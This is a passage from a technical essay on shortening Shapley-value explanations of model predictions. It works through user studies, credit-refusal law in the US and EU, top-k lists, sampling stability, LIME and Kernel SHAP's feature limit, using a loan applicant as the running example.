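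The 69.5% is less impressive when compared with the results of participants who saw random numbers in place of real importance scores. With the sparse data, they chose correctly 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues think they may have picked whichever model had the smaller error on the listing shown, which would have been right in six cases out of ten. With the dense data, participants who saw SHAP scores did only about three percentage points better than those who saw random numbers. Changing the length of an explanation can't be expected to matter much when the explanation barely helps, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of length in tasks where explanations are useful.

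Technical training doesn't remove the difficulty. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists look for six problems that the researchers had planted in a dataset and model. Five used SHAP plots and six used plots of an additive model. The data scientists found 2.5 problems on average, yet rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One problem was a pair of features that both recorded education, which can split the credit between them as copied features do, and only three of the 11 noticed it.

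Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those who used SHAP plots read them less accurately than those who used the additive model's plots, and reported more mental effort. Some participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model but were no less likely to consider it ready for deployment, and few said they were suspicious. Kaur and colleagues did not vary the number of features, so their results don't show whether shorter plots would have helped. The results suggest that the reader's experience matters, since more experienced data scientists were less easily misled. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied 23 data scientists and likewise found that novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts were more concerned with efficiency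 and more cautious.

### Learning how a system works and what to change

Completeness is more valuable to people who want to understand a system they use repeatedly. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) tested this with a music service that recommended songs. According to Miller, they varied the explanation's soundness (whether what it tells people is correct) and its completeness (whether it identifies all the underlying causes). For example, one group received explanations with low soundness and high completeness, and another received a medium amount of each. Lage and colleagues report that completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of how the system worked. The study was qualitative, so it gives no figure for how much completeness is enough.

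People also seem to want more than one suggested change when they ask what would alter a decision. According to Keane and colleagues, Förster and colleagues ran a series of studies in 2020 that varied how many features a counterfactual explanation changed. Participants rated explanations with two or three changes much better than those with one. These are ratings, so participants may just have found a single change too little to be believable. Still, the results count against the assumption that the shortest explanation is always best.

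Two more recent papers vary the number of features without testing the effect on people. *CoAX* (2026) ran virtual experiments with a computer model of how users understand explanations. Without an explanation, the simulated users understood the system less well as the number of attributes grew. When they had attributions, computed with SHAP and other methods, more attributes improved their understanding. Whether this holds for people depends on how well the simulation represents real readers. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) built small regression tables from the 3, 5 or 7 features with the largest SHAP values and measured how closely each table reproduced the original model. The largest improvement often came between three and five features. The paper did not measure how much of a table a person takes in.

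So no single length is likely to be best for everyone. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) recommends fitting the length to the reader, since a data scientist may be willing to work through a long explanation, while a layperson has less time. The reader's task seems at least as important. Someone auditing the lender's model needs the full list, because even a small entry may reveal a problem. A refused applicant mainly needs to check the decision for errors and work out what to do next. A handful of reasons is a sensible guess for that purpose, but none of these experiments gave refused applicants shorter and longer versions of the same Shapley explanation.

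### The principal reasons for refusing credit

American law offers some guidance on how many reasons a lender should give. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The regulation sets no maximum number of reasons, but its official commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, limits the key factors that accompany a credit score to four, plus the number of recent credit inquiries if that was also a key factor.

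The commentary to Regulation B also says that reasons for a refusal based on a credit score must relate to factors the scoring system actually used, which is another reason for lenders to prefer interventional removal. It forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The suggested maximum of four reasons is therefore advice about what helps applicants, and a lender with five principal reasons must still give all five.

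A lender that uses Shapley values can compute them for the refused applicant, discard those that helped the applicant, and put the largest of the rest into words. In the loan example, the reasons are missed payments, the card balance, the short credit history and the recent credit applications. Long employment has the second-largest value in absolute size, but it lowered the risk score, so it can't be a reason for refusal. The list of principal reasons therefore differs from a top-k list, which ranks features by absolute size.

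The lender also has to choose a reference. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both written for points-based scorecards. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of applicants who only just qualified. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. In an additive model, the shortfall on each factor is its interventional Shapley value, with the chosen group as the reference.

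The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose the values we have used so far are also the values against the average of all applicants, and that applicants who only just qualify score 0.51 on average and often have a few missed payments. The refused applicant's values might then be as follows.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just qualified |
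|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| Long employment | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Card balance near its limit | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| Short credit history | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Recent credit applications | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Loan amount | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Few accounts | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Recent change of address | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Total | +0.42 | +0.21 |

With the second reference, the loan amount replaces missed payments in the top four. The second list seems more useful to this applicant because it shows what separates them from people who got a loan. People also usually have this kind of contrast in mind when they ask why something happened. But the commentary allows either reference, so two lenders with identical models could send the same applicant different reasons.

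In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons however complicated its model is. A lender can't defend itself by saying its algorithm is too opaque for it to identify the reasons. The Bureau added that methods which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. Under Circular 2023-03, lenders may not tick the nearest item on the Bureau's sample checklist of common reasons if it doesn't reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. So an explanation with few enough reasons can still break the rules if those reasons are too general.

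Circulars are guidance, and the Bureau can withdraw them. The duty to give specific principal reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so withdrawing the circulars wouldn't remove it.

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested whether software can meet this duty. In a study first published in 2022, they applied commercial and open-source explanation tools, including SHAP, to credit risk models. Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to a model's decisions, even when the model was complex. But quality varied, and no tool was best for every regulatory task, so a lender can't assume its reasons are accurate just because they come from a well-known method. The study didn't test whether four is the right number of reasons to give applicants.

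### Concise and intelligible explanations in Europe

European law sets no comparable number. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's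 interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The eight Shapley values for the refused applicant are more concise than the model's formula, but a table or plot of them probably wouldn't be intelligible to most people. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts think GDPR explanations require, collected reactions to SHAP plots. One participant thought the plot made the model understandable, but others called it "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and two thought it could mislead. Several wanted more information about the individual features, and one preferred written text to plots. These complaints are mostly about presentation and missing context, and cutting the plot to three bars would not fix them. Participants also saw some value in the explanations for customers who wanted to contest a decision, and one remarked that people can do so "even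 if they do not understand the explanation".

The Court suggested that it might also be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. The lender could tell the refused applicant in one sentence that if missed payments and the card balance had both been at their reference values, the score would have been 0.46 and the lender would have approved the loan.

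## Showing only the largest values

The simplest way to shorten a Shapley explanation is to compute every value and show only the largest. The standard plots in the SHAP software do this by default once a model has more than ten features.

### What the plots leave out

A waterfall plot explains a single prediction. It starts at the reference output, and each row moves the score by one feature's Shapley value until the last row reaches the prediction. SHAP sorts the features by the absolute size of these values and, if there are too many to show, combines the smallest in one row at the bottom. In the example in SHAP's *waterfall plot* documentation, nine of the twelve features have their own rows, and the tenth row holds the sum of the other three.

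The bar plot also stops at ten bars by default. For one case, each bar is a feature's Shapley value, and for many cases it is the feature's average absolute value, as the page on SHAP's *bar plot* explains. The beeswarm plot draws a dot for every case and ranks the features by the same average. A ranking over many cases can hide what matters most in one of them. If a recent change of address adds 0.30 to the score of 2% of applicants and nothing to anyone else's, its average is 0.006, so it ranks below a feature that adds 0.01 for everyone.

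Some plots leave out the remainder. Since March 2025, users have been able to draw SHAP's beeswarm plot without the sum of the other features, according to its *Release notes* (2026). The R package shapviz used to combine the remaining features into an extra bar in its importance plot, but its developers removed that bar. The Python package shapiq includes such a bar, with a label such as "Sum of 5 other features".

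The refused applicant has only eight features, so a default waterfall plot would show them all. To show three, the lender would set the limit to four rows, and the fourth row would combine the other five features. Their values sum to +0.28, so this combined row, which doesn't name a feature, would have the longest bar in the plot.

### Measuring what is hidden

The most direct measure of a top-k list is the share of the absolute total that it covers:

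$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_i|}$$

Here $T_k$ contains the $k$ features with the largest absolute values. In the loan example, the absolute values of all eight features sum to 0.66.

| Features listed | Last feature added | Share covered | Sum of listed values | Sum left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments | 24% | +0.16 | +0.26 |
| 2 | Long employment | 42% | +0.04 | +0.38 |
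| 3 | Card balance near its limit | 58% | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| 4 | Short credit history | 70% | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| 5 | Recent credit applications | 80% | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| 6 | Loan amount | 89% | +0.35 | +0.07 |
| 7 | Few accounts | 95% | +0.39 | +0.03 |
| 8 | Recent change of address | 100% | +0.42 | 0 |

It takes seven of the eight features to cover 90% of the absolute total. Adding a feature to the list can also leave more of the gap unexplained. Adding long employment after missed payments raises the coverage but increases the sum of the omitted values from 0.26 to 0.38.

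Coverage depends on where we cut the list. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, instead measure how spread out the whole explanation is. They divide each absolute value by the absolute total, which gives shares $p_i$ that sum to 1, and define the explanation's complexity as the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

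The entropy $H$ is zero if one feature has the whole total, and its maximum is $\ln n$, when all $n$ features have equal shares. It is easier to interpret as $e^H$, the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy. For the refused applicant, $H$ is 1.96 and $e^H$ is about 7.1, close to the maximum of 8.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure the inequality of incomes, can serve the same purpose. If $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the absolute values from smallest to largest, it is

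$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,a_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

The Gini index is 0 when all the values are equal and $1 - 1/n$ when only one of the $n$ features has a nonzero value, so a high index means a sparse explanation. The refused applicant's explanation has an index of 0.27, out of a maximum of 0.875 for eight features.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity. Suppose one of a hundred features has half the total absolute value and the other 99 share the rest equally. The entropy corresponds to about 20 equally important features, but many readers would see one main reason and a lot of small ones. The same review describes a measure by Nguyen and Martínez that counts how many of the important features we must keep for the model's expected loss to stay within a chosen tolerance.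 Similarly, for the loan, we must keep the seven features with the largest values for the score to stay within 0.05 of 0.72 when all the other features are at their reference values.

A shortened list can also score well on a measure of quality despite what it leaves out. Bhatt and colleagues propose measuring faithfulness by resetting random groups of features, all of the same size, to their reference values and correlating the change in the output with the sum of those features' Shapley values. The refused applicant's full list scores a perfect 1. If we keep the three largest values and set the other five to zero, the correlation is still 0.92, although the three account for only a third of the gap. The correlation stays high because the list still separates the features with large effects from the rest, and correlation doesn't measure how much of the total is missing.

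### How a cut list can mislead

Suppose the lender shows the refused applicant only the three largest Shapley values, which are for missed payments, long employment and the card balance. If those three features stayed as they are for the applicant and the rest were set to their reference values, the score would be 0.44. That is below the limit of 0.515, so the lender would approve the loan. The three Shapley values therefore don't account for the refusal, even though they are correct.

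Small omitted values can add up to a large effect. None of the five omitted values is above 0.08, but their sum is larger than any value on the list. The problem can be worse with more features. If ten features receive 0.02 each and ninety receive 0.005 each, the top ten account for 0.20 of the gap and the other ninety for 0.45.

Omitted values can also cancel, so showing their sum can still hide a large effect. Suppose the lender lists the four largest values that count against the applicant, as it might in a refusal letter. They sum to 0.41, and a row for the other four features would show just +0.01, so the list would look almost complete. But that row combines −0.12 for long employment, the second-largest effect in the explanation, with +0.13 from three other features. An applicant who is about to change jobs might want to know about the employment effect. The lender could avoid this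 problem by showing separate sums for the omitted positive and negative values.

### Interactions

In the additive loan model, each listed value equals that feature's effect on the score. That is no longer true when features interact. Suppose model A adds 0.32 to the score if an applicant has missed payments, a card balance near its limit, or both, while model B adds 0.32 only if the applicant has both. For an applicant with both, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.16 in either model. If we list only missed payments, the entry is +0.16 for either model, but missed payments alone would raise the score by 0.32 in model A and by nothing in model B.

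The features with the $k$ largest values also aren't always the $k$ features with the largest joint effect. Suppose the first model also adds 0.15 for a short credit history. Missed payments and the card balance still have the two largest values, and together they raise the score by 0.32. But missed payments and the short credit history would together raise it by 0.47.

Listing interactions as separate entries makes the list much longer, since eight features form 28 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Interaction plots therefore need to be cut at a smaller number of features, and SHAP's show seven by default.

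### When sampling changes the list

Software usually estimates Shapley values by sampling, so running it twice can give two different lists of the top k features. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) argue in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that this seriously undermines the credibility of the explanations, because people often care more about which features rank highest than about the exact values.

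The risk is greatest for features near the cutoff. Suppose the loan model had interactions but the same eight Shapley values, and the amount each feature adds to a random coalition had a standard deviation of 0.10. In a list of four, the short credit history (0.08) should take the last place, ahead of recent credit applications (0.07). If we estimate each value from 100 independent samples, recent credit applications will rank above the short credit history about 24% of the time. With 1,000 samples each, this falls to about 1%.

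Taking more samples for every feature is wasteful, since a rough estimate is enough to keep the recent change of address, at 0.03, out of the top four. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, therefore treat finding the top $k$ features as a separate problem from estimating every value. An estimate can be quite inaccurate as long as its feature ends up on the right side of the cut. If feature $i$ belongs on the list and feature $j$ doesn't, the chance that sampling puts them in the wrong order is approximately

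$$P(\hat\phi_i \le \hat\phi_j) \approx \Phi\left(-\sqrt{M}\,\frac{\phi_i-\phi_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right), \qquad \sigma_{ij}^2 = \sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}$$

where $M$ is the number of samples per feature, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of what feature $i$ adds, and $\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}$ is the covariance between the samples for the two features. If the samples rise and fall together, much of the error cancels when we compare the two features. In the example above, a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the chance of a swap with 100 samples from 24% to about 6%, even though neither estimate would be any more accurate on its own.

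### Searching only for the top k

Kolpaczki and colleagues try to produce this correlation by testing all the features against the same coalition. Their algorithm, Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS), works as follows:

1. Pick a size from 0 to $n$ at random, then pick a random coalition of that size.
2. Evaluate the value function for this coalition.
3. For each feature in turn, evaluate it again with that feature removed if the coalition contains it, or added if it doesn't. The difference is one sample of what the feature adds.
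4. Repeat until the budget runs out, average each feature's samples, and return the $k$ features with the highest averages.

With eight features, each round takes nine evaluations. Sampling the features separately would take sixteen, because each sample needs a coalition with the feature and one without it.

The averages still estimate the ordinary Shapley values. For example, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/168 to the step that adds missed payments to long employment and the card balance. CMCS measures this step if it draws only long employment and the card balance, with probability 1/9 × 1/28 = 1/252, or all three features, with probability 1/9 × 1/56 = 1/504. These probabilities add up to 1/168.

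Two extensions of CMCS use more of the sampling budget on features near the top-$k$ cutoff. Greedy CMCS estimates the chance that each feature in the current top $k$ should swap places with each feature outside it, then favours the most uncertain pairs in the next round. CMCS@K samples only the pair whose confidence intervals overlap most. This rule comes from SHAP@K, an earlier algorithm by Kariyappa and colleagues.

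The researchers tested these algorithms on ten tasks with 10 to 20 features, few enough to compute the exact values for comparison. They measured how far the value of a wrongly included or excluded feature was from the $k$-th highest value. For instance, choosing recent credit applications (0.07) instead of the short credit history (0.08) would be an error of 0.01. With the same number of evaluations, CMCS was about as accurate as sampling random orders at estimating every value, but clearly better at finding the top $k$. When more evaluations were allowed, concentrating them on doubtful features halved the error again.

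The results were less impressive against stronger competitors. With a fixed budget, Greedy CMCS and CMCS@K mostly did about as well as KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression-based estimator. Stratified SVARM beat them at explaining a model's overall performance, but not at explaining single predictions.

CMCS@K did best when it had to guarantee finding the top five features, with an error of at most 0.0005, at least 99% of the time. It needed the fewest evaluations on average in nine of the ten tasks. For single income predictions with 14 features, it needed 14,406, while SHAP@K with ordinary sampling needed 18,464. But 14 features form only 16,384 coalitions, so computing the exact values would take about as many evaluations. In six of the ten tasks, CMCS@K used more evaluations than there were coalitions. It saved much more in a credit task with 20 features, where it needed 16,437 evaluations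 and an exact calculation would need more than a million.

These algorithms look for the highest values, not the highest absolute values, so they would leave long employment off the list. That suits a lender looking for reasons to refuse, but SHAP's plots rank features by absolute value. Kolpaczki and colleagues suggest finding the highest absolute values as future work.

### Testing a ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker offer tests of whether a ranking based on existing estimates is reliable. A feature can come first by luck, and we notice it because it came first, so their test calculates how surprising its lead would be given that it came out ahead. With two equally precise estimates and no close rivals, this is the same as an ordinary two-sided test. Suppose the estimates for the short credit history and recent credit applications equal their true values, 0.08 and 0.07. With the standard deviation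 of 0.10 used above, the p-value is 0.48 after 100 samples each and 0.025 after 1,000.

To check the order of a list, one tests the first feature against all the others, then the second against all those below it, and so on until a test fails. At a significance level of 0.05, the ranks verified before the failure are all correct with at least 95% probability. To check only which features belong on the list, one chooses $k$ in advance and tests each listed feature against each omitted one. This can succeed even when the order within the list is uncertain. The stated error rate of this second method is not guaranteed if one chooses $k$ after looking at the values, for example by cutting the list at the widest gap.

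Sampling until a test succeeds causes a similar problem, because each extra check is another chance to succeed by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker provide two algorithms that account for this. One uses a type of sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, which stays valid however often one checks the data. The other calculates how many more samples each doubtful pair needs. On census income data, these algorithms gave more stable top-five lists than the standard method of sampling Shapley values.

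Goldwasser and Hooker criticise SHAP@K for allowing a wrong feature on the list if its value is close enough to that of the right one. For many purposes, this allowance seems acceptable. Separating two features with almost equal values may take a huge number of samples, and if the values are exactly equal, there is no correct order. A lender with two such features at the cutoff could list both.

The tests also cover only sampling error. Changing the reference moved missed payments from first place to fifth among the reasons for refusal, which no amount of sampling would have revealed. Retraining the model could change the ranking too. In SHAP's waterfall example, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers a person's predicted chance of a high income. According to the documentation, finding out why would require a closer look at the data, more careful training and repeated fits on resampled data.

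### When a cut list is sound

Showing only the largest values leaves out little when a few features dominate. Suppose a second applicant also scores 0.72. Missed payments receive +0.25, the card balance +0.13 and recent credit applications +0.02. Three other features receive +0.01 each, long employment −0.01 and the change of address zero. The top two features cover 86% of the absolute total, and the entropy corresponds to about 3.2 equally important features.

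The lender could show this applicant two features and a remainder of +0.04, the sum of +0.05 and −0.01. The two features alone bring the score to 0.68, and resetting any of the others to their reference values can't bring the score below 0.67, since the only negative value left out is −0.01. If the values came from sampling, the ranking would also be easy to verify, because the second feature is 0.11 ahead of the third. If the model had interactions, the lender couldn't rely on adding the values, but it could run the model with only the listed features at the applicant's values and check that the result is still a refusal.

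For the first applicant, the shortest top-k list that passes this check has four features. It brings the score to 0.52, only 0.005 above the limit, and leaves a remainder of +0.20 that is larger than any value on the list.

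## Regressions that keep only a few features

A top-k list starts from the full set of Shapley values and discards most of them. We can instead fix the number of features first and use regression to find the few numbers that best reproduce the model's outputs. To do this, we run the model on many altered versions of the case and fit a weighted sum of a few features to the results. LIME, the method Molnar suggested for laypeople, works this way. Since March 2025, one of the standard explainers in the SHAP software has also done so by default.

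### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They argue that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction from hundreds or thousands of contributions, even if each one is open to inspection. LIME therefore takes the length of the explanation, $K$, as an input. It works as follows:

1. Describe the case by simple inputs that are either on or off. For a text, each input is a word. For an image, it is a patch of similar pixels, which turns grey when it is off. For the loan, we can let "on" mean the applicant's value and "off" the reference value.
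2. Switch off random selections of these inputs and run the model on each altered case.
3. Give each altered case $z$ a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original case $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Use the lasso to choose $K$ inputs.
5. Fit an ordinary weighted regression to those $K$ inputs and report its coefficients.

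The lasso minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|$, on the size of the coefficients $\beta_i$. If $\lambda$ is large enough, every coefficient is zero. As $\lambda$ falls, features enter the regression, usually one at a time, and LIME stops when it has $K$ of them. The penalty makes their coefficients too small, so the last step refits the coefficients without the penalty. Trying every set of $K$ features would be more reliable but usually takes far too long.

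A short list of features can be enough to expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

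These steps don't force the coefficients to sum to the prediction gap. LIME's software fits an intercept, which can differ from the reference output, and the original case is only one of the points the regression tries to fit. A toy model from Lundberg and Lee shows how large the difference can be. It gives a sickness score of 5 to someone with either a fever or a cough, 2 to someone with both, and 0 to someone with neither. For a patient with both, the gap is 2 and each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. Suppose LIME tries all four combinations and halves the weight for each symptom it removes. The best fit then has an intercept of 3.56 and gives each symptom a coefficient of −1/3, so the coefficients sum to −2/3.

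The negative sign is reasonable, because removing either symptom raises this patient's score from 2 to 5. LIME describes how the score changes near this case, whereas Shapley values divide up the difference between the patient's score and the reference score. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to assign credit for the score, and the most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. But the task was to divide a total, as Shapley values do, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer SHAP for other questions.

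For the refused applicant, suppose LIME tries all 256 combinations and again halves the weight for each feature it switches off. Limited to three features, it selects missed payments, long employment and the card balance. Their coefficients are 0.16, −0.12 and 0.10, the same as their Shapley values, because the loan model is additive and this weighting keeps the eight inputs uncorrelated. The coefficients sum to 0.14, and the intercept is 0.49 instead of the reference score of 0.30 because it includes some of the other features' effect. LIME therefore describes the three effects accurately here but does not account for the applicant's score, which it fits as 0.63 instead of 0.72.

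### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee kept LIME's regression but changed the weights so that the coefficients would be Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, solves

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\varnothing\neq S\neq N}\pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

subject to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing).$$

The formula for $\pi(S)$ divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite and the regression has to match both exactly. Matching the empty coalition fixes the intercept at the reference output, and matching the full one makes the values sum to the gap. Telesens' *Kernel SHAP* (2020) imposes this sum in the usual way, by eliminating one unknown. In the loan example, we replace the eighth value with 0.42 minus the sum of the other seven, then fit those seven to the remaining 254 coalitions.

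With eight features, a coalition of one or seven features has a weight of 1/8, and a coalition of four has a weight of 1/160. The small coalitions show a feature's effect when almost no others are present, and the large ones show its effect when almost all the others are. LIME instead gives the lowest weights to the coalitions with the fewest features, since these are furthest from the case being explained. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* found that the choice between the two weightings significantly changes how non-linear effects are divided among features.

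A regression can reproduce an average over orders of arrival because, as Lundberg and Lee point out, the Shapley formula is a difference of means, and a mean is the least-squares estimate for a set of numbers. While preparing their paper, they discovered that econometricians had published an equivalent result in 1988. According to *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), other weightings also lead to recognisable coefficients, so the Shapley value is one of several summaries that this kind of regression can produce.

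The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it uses every coalition, but with a hundred features it has to use a sample of them. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that the proof of exactness covers only the complete set of coalitions, and that Lundberg and Lee relied on simulations to show that a much smaller number can give values close to the exact ones.

The proof also requires a regression without a penalty, but Lundberg and Lee added a lasso step in their experiments, one of which explained a decision tree that used only 3 of 100 features. *An unexpected unity* reports that penalised regression estimated the Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a sample of orders, both for this tree and for one with ten features. The lasso is a sensible way to estimate the values for the first tree, because the 97 unused features have Shapley values of exactly zero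 and the lasso helps to stop sampling noise from giving them small non-zero ones. It becomes a problem when the regression is allowed to keep fewer features than have non-zero Shapley values.

### The limit of ten

The SHAP software implements Kernel SHAP as KernelExplainer, whose `l1_reg` setting controls how it selects features. SHAP's documentation describes the procedure as a "debiased lasso", meaning that the lasso selects the features and a second regression, without the penalty, calculates their values. The user can ask for a fixed number of features, set the strength of the penalty, or use a statistical criterion (AIC or BIC) to balance the quality of the fit against the number of features. According to the documentation, the values sum to the prediction gap, so the second regression has to divide the whole gap among the selected features.

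KernelExplainer has used `num_features(10)` by default since version 0.47.0, released on 5 March 2025. By default, it therefore returns at most ten non-zero values for a prediction, however many features the model uses.

The previous default, `auto`, selected features by AIC, but only if the software had evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions. By default, the software evaluates up to 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature. This covers every coalition for up to eleven features and more than 20% of them for up to thirteen. The old default therefore dropped features only in models with at least fourteen, and it set no fixed limit on how many it kept. The new default always drops at least one feature from a model with eleven.

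The change had been planned for years. A tutorial by Contextual AI reproduces a warning from the SHAP software that version 0.29 would introduce the new default, but it didn't arrive until 0.47.0. The release notes for that version didn't mention it, so someone who upgraded could have seen entries disappear from an explanation without knowing why. The documentation also still calls KernelExplainer's output Shapley values, which is generally wrong under the default setting when more than ten features have non-zero Shapley values for a prediction.

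SHAP's TreeExplainer doesn't have this limit, because it calculates the values from the structure of the trees without fitting a regression. For a forest that uses forty features, it can return forty non-zero values, while KernelExplainer returns ten by default. This difference comes from KernelExplainer's feature selection, though a user might mistake it for sampling error. To remove it, the user has to turn the selection off, since taking more samples would not help. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the documentation for another package built on the SHAP software, lists `0` and `False` as settings that do this.

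### Where the omitted amount goes

The limit of ten doesn't affect the refused applicant, who has only eight features. If the lender sets the limit to three, the three remaining values have to sum to 0.42, so they can't all be Shapley values. We can calculate them from the regression.

Assume that the software evaluates every coalition. Let $\phi$ be the list of Shapley values and $\beta$ any other list with the same sum, and write $d_i=\beta_i-\phi_i$ for the differences, which sum to zero. Let $L$ be the weighted squared error that Kernel SHAP minimises. Since $\phi$ has the smallest error of all lists with this sum, the terms that are linear in $d$ cancel, leaving

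$$L(\beta)-L(\phi)=\sum_{\varnothing\neq S\neq N}\pi(S)\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}d_i\Bigr)^2.$$

Expanding the square gives a term $d_i^2$ for every feature in $S$ and a term $d_id_j$ for every ordered pair of different features in $S$. Let $A$ be the total weight of the coalitions that contain a given feature, and $B$ the total weight of those that contain a given pair. Because the differences sum to zero, the products $d_id_j$ over all ordered pairs sum to $-\sum_i d_i^2$. The right-hand side is therefore $(A-B)\sum_i d_i^2$.

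Here $A-B$ is the total weight of the coalitions that contain one given feature but not another. All coalitions of size $s$ together weigh $(n-1)/(s(n-s))$, and a fraction $s(n-s)/(n(n-1))$ of them contain the first feature but not the second. Multiplying the two gives $1/n$ for every size. There are $n-1$ sizes, so

$$L(\beta)-L(\phi)=\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\beta_i-\phi_i)^2.$$

The best short list is therefore the one closest to the Shapley values in ordinary squared distance, among the lists that have the right sum. If we keep $k$ features and the omitted Shapley values sum to $r$, the kept values have to absorb $r$. The squared distance is smallest when they share it equally, so each kept feature receives $\phi_i+r/k$. The squared distance is then

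$$\sum_{i\ \text{omitted}}\phi_i^2+\frac{r^2}{k}.$$

The table applies this to two sets of three features and compares them with the LIME fit.

| Feature | Shapley value | LIME, limit of three | Kernel SHAP, three largest | Kernel SHAP, best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.253 | 0.187 |
| Long employment | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.027 | 0 |
| Card balance near its limit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.193 | 0.127 |
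| Short credit history | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Other four features | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Squared distance from the Shapley values | 0 | 0.0174 | 0.0435 | 0.0275 |

If we keep only the three largest Shapley values, the omitted 0.28 is split equally among them, adding 0.093 to each. The 0.28 is then attributed to missed payments, long employment and the card balance, although it belongs to the short credit history, the recent applications and three other features.

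The added amount can mislead the applicant about the decision. An explanation that gives missed payments 0.253 suggests that, with the reference payment record, the score would have been 0.467, low enough for approval. The score would actually have been 0.56, and the lender would still have refused. The added amount can also change a value's sign. If we keep only missed payments and long employment, the omitted values sum to 0.38 and each feature receives an extra 0.19. Long employment then has a value of +0.07, as if it had counted against the applicant.

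The distortion can be larger in a model with many features. In the earlier example, ten features have Shapley values of 0.02 and ninety have 0.005. If the default keeps the ten features with the larger values, the ninety omitted values together add 0.045 to each of them, so an exact fit would report 0.065 instead of 0.02. With so many features, the actual output would also contain sampling error.

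The method does little harm when the omitted values sum to almost zero and none is large. For the tree that used 3 of 100 features, the other 97 values are zero, so refitting on those three leaves their values unchanged. For the second applicant, missed payments and card balance account for nearly the whole gap, and keeping only those two would change their values from 0.25 and 0.13 to 0.27 and 0.15.

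A sparse Kernel SHAP explanation keeps efficiency but generally breaks other axioms, as any short list must. I would rather show applicants the top-k list with an explicit remainder, because its entries are still correct and applicants can see how much is missing.

### Which features the regression selects

In the table, the best set of three features omits long employment, even though it has the second-largest Shapley value in absolute size. The "top features" that `num_features` selects, according to the documentation, may therefore not be the ones with the largest Shapley values. Long employment has a negative value, so if it is kept, the values of the other kept features have to add up to a larger total, which makes the fit worse than leaving it out. Leaving it out is still slightly better with a limit of four, but from five features upwards the best set includes it.

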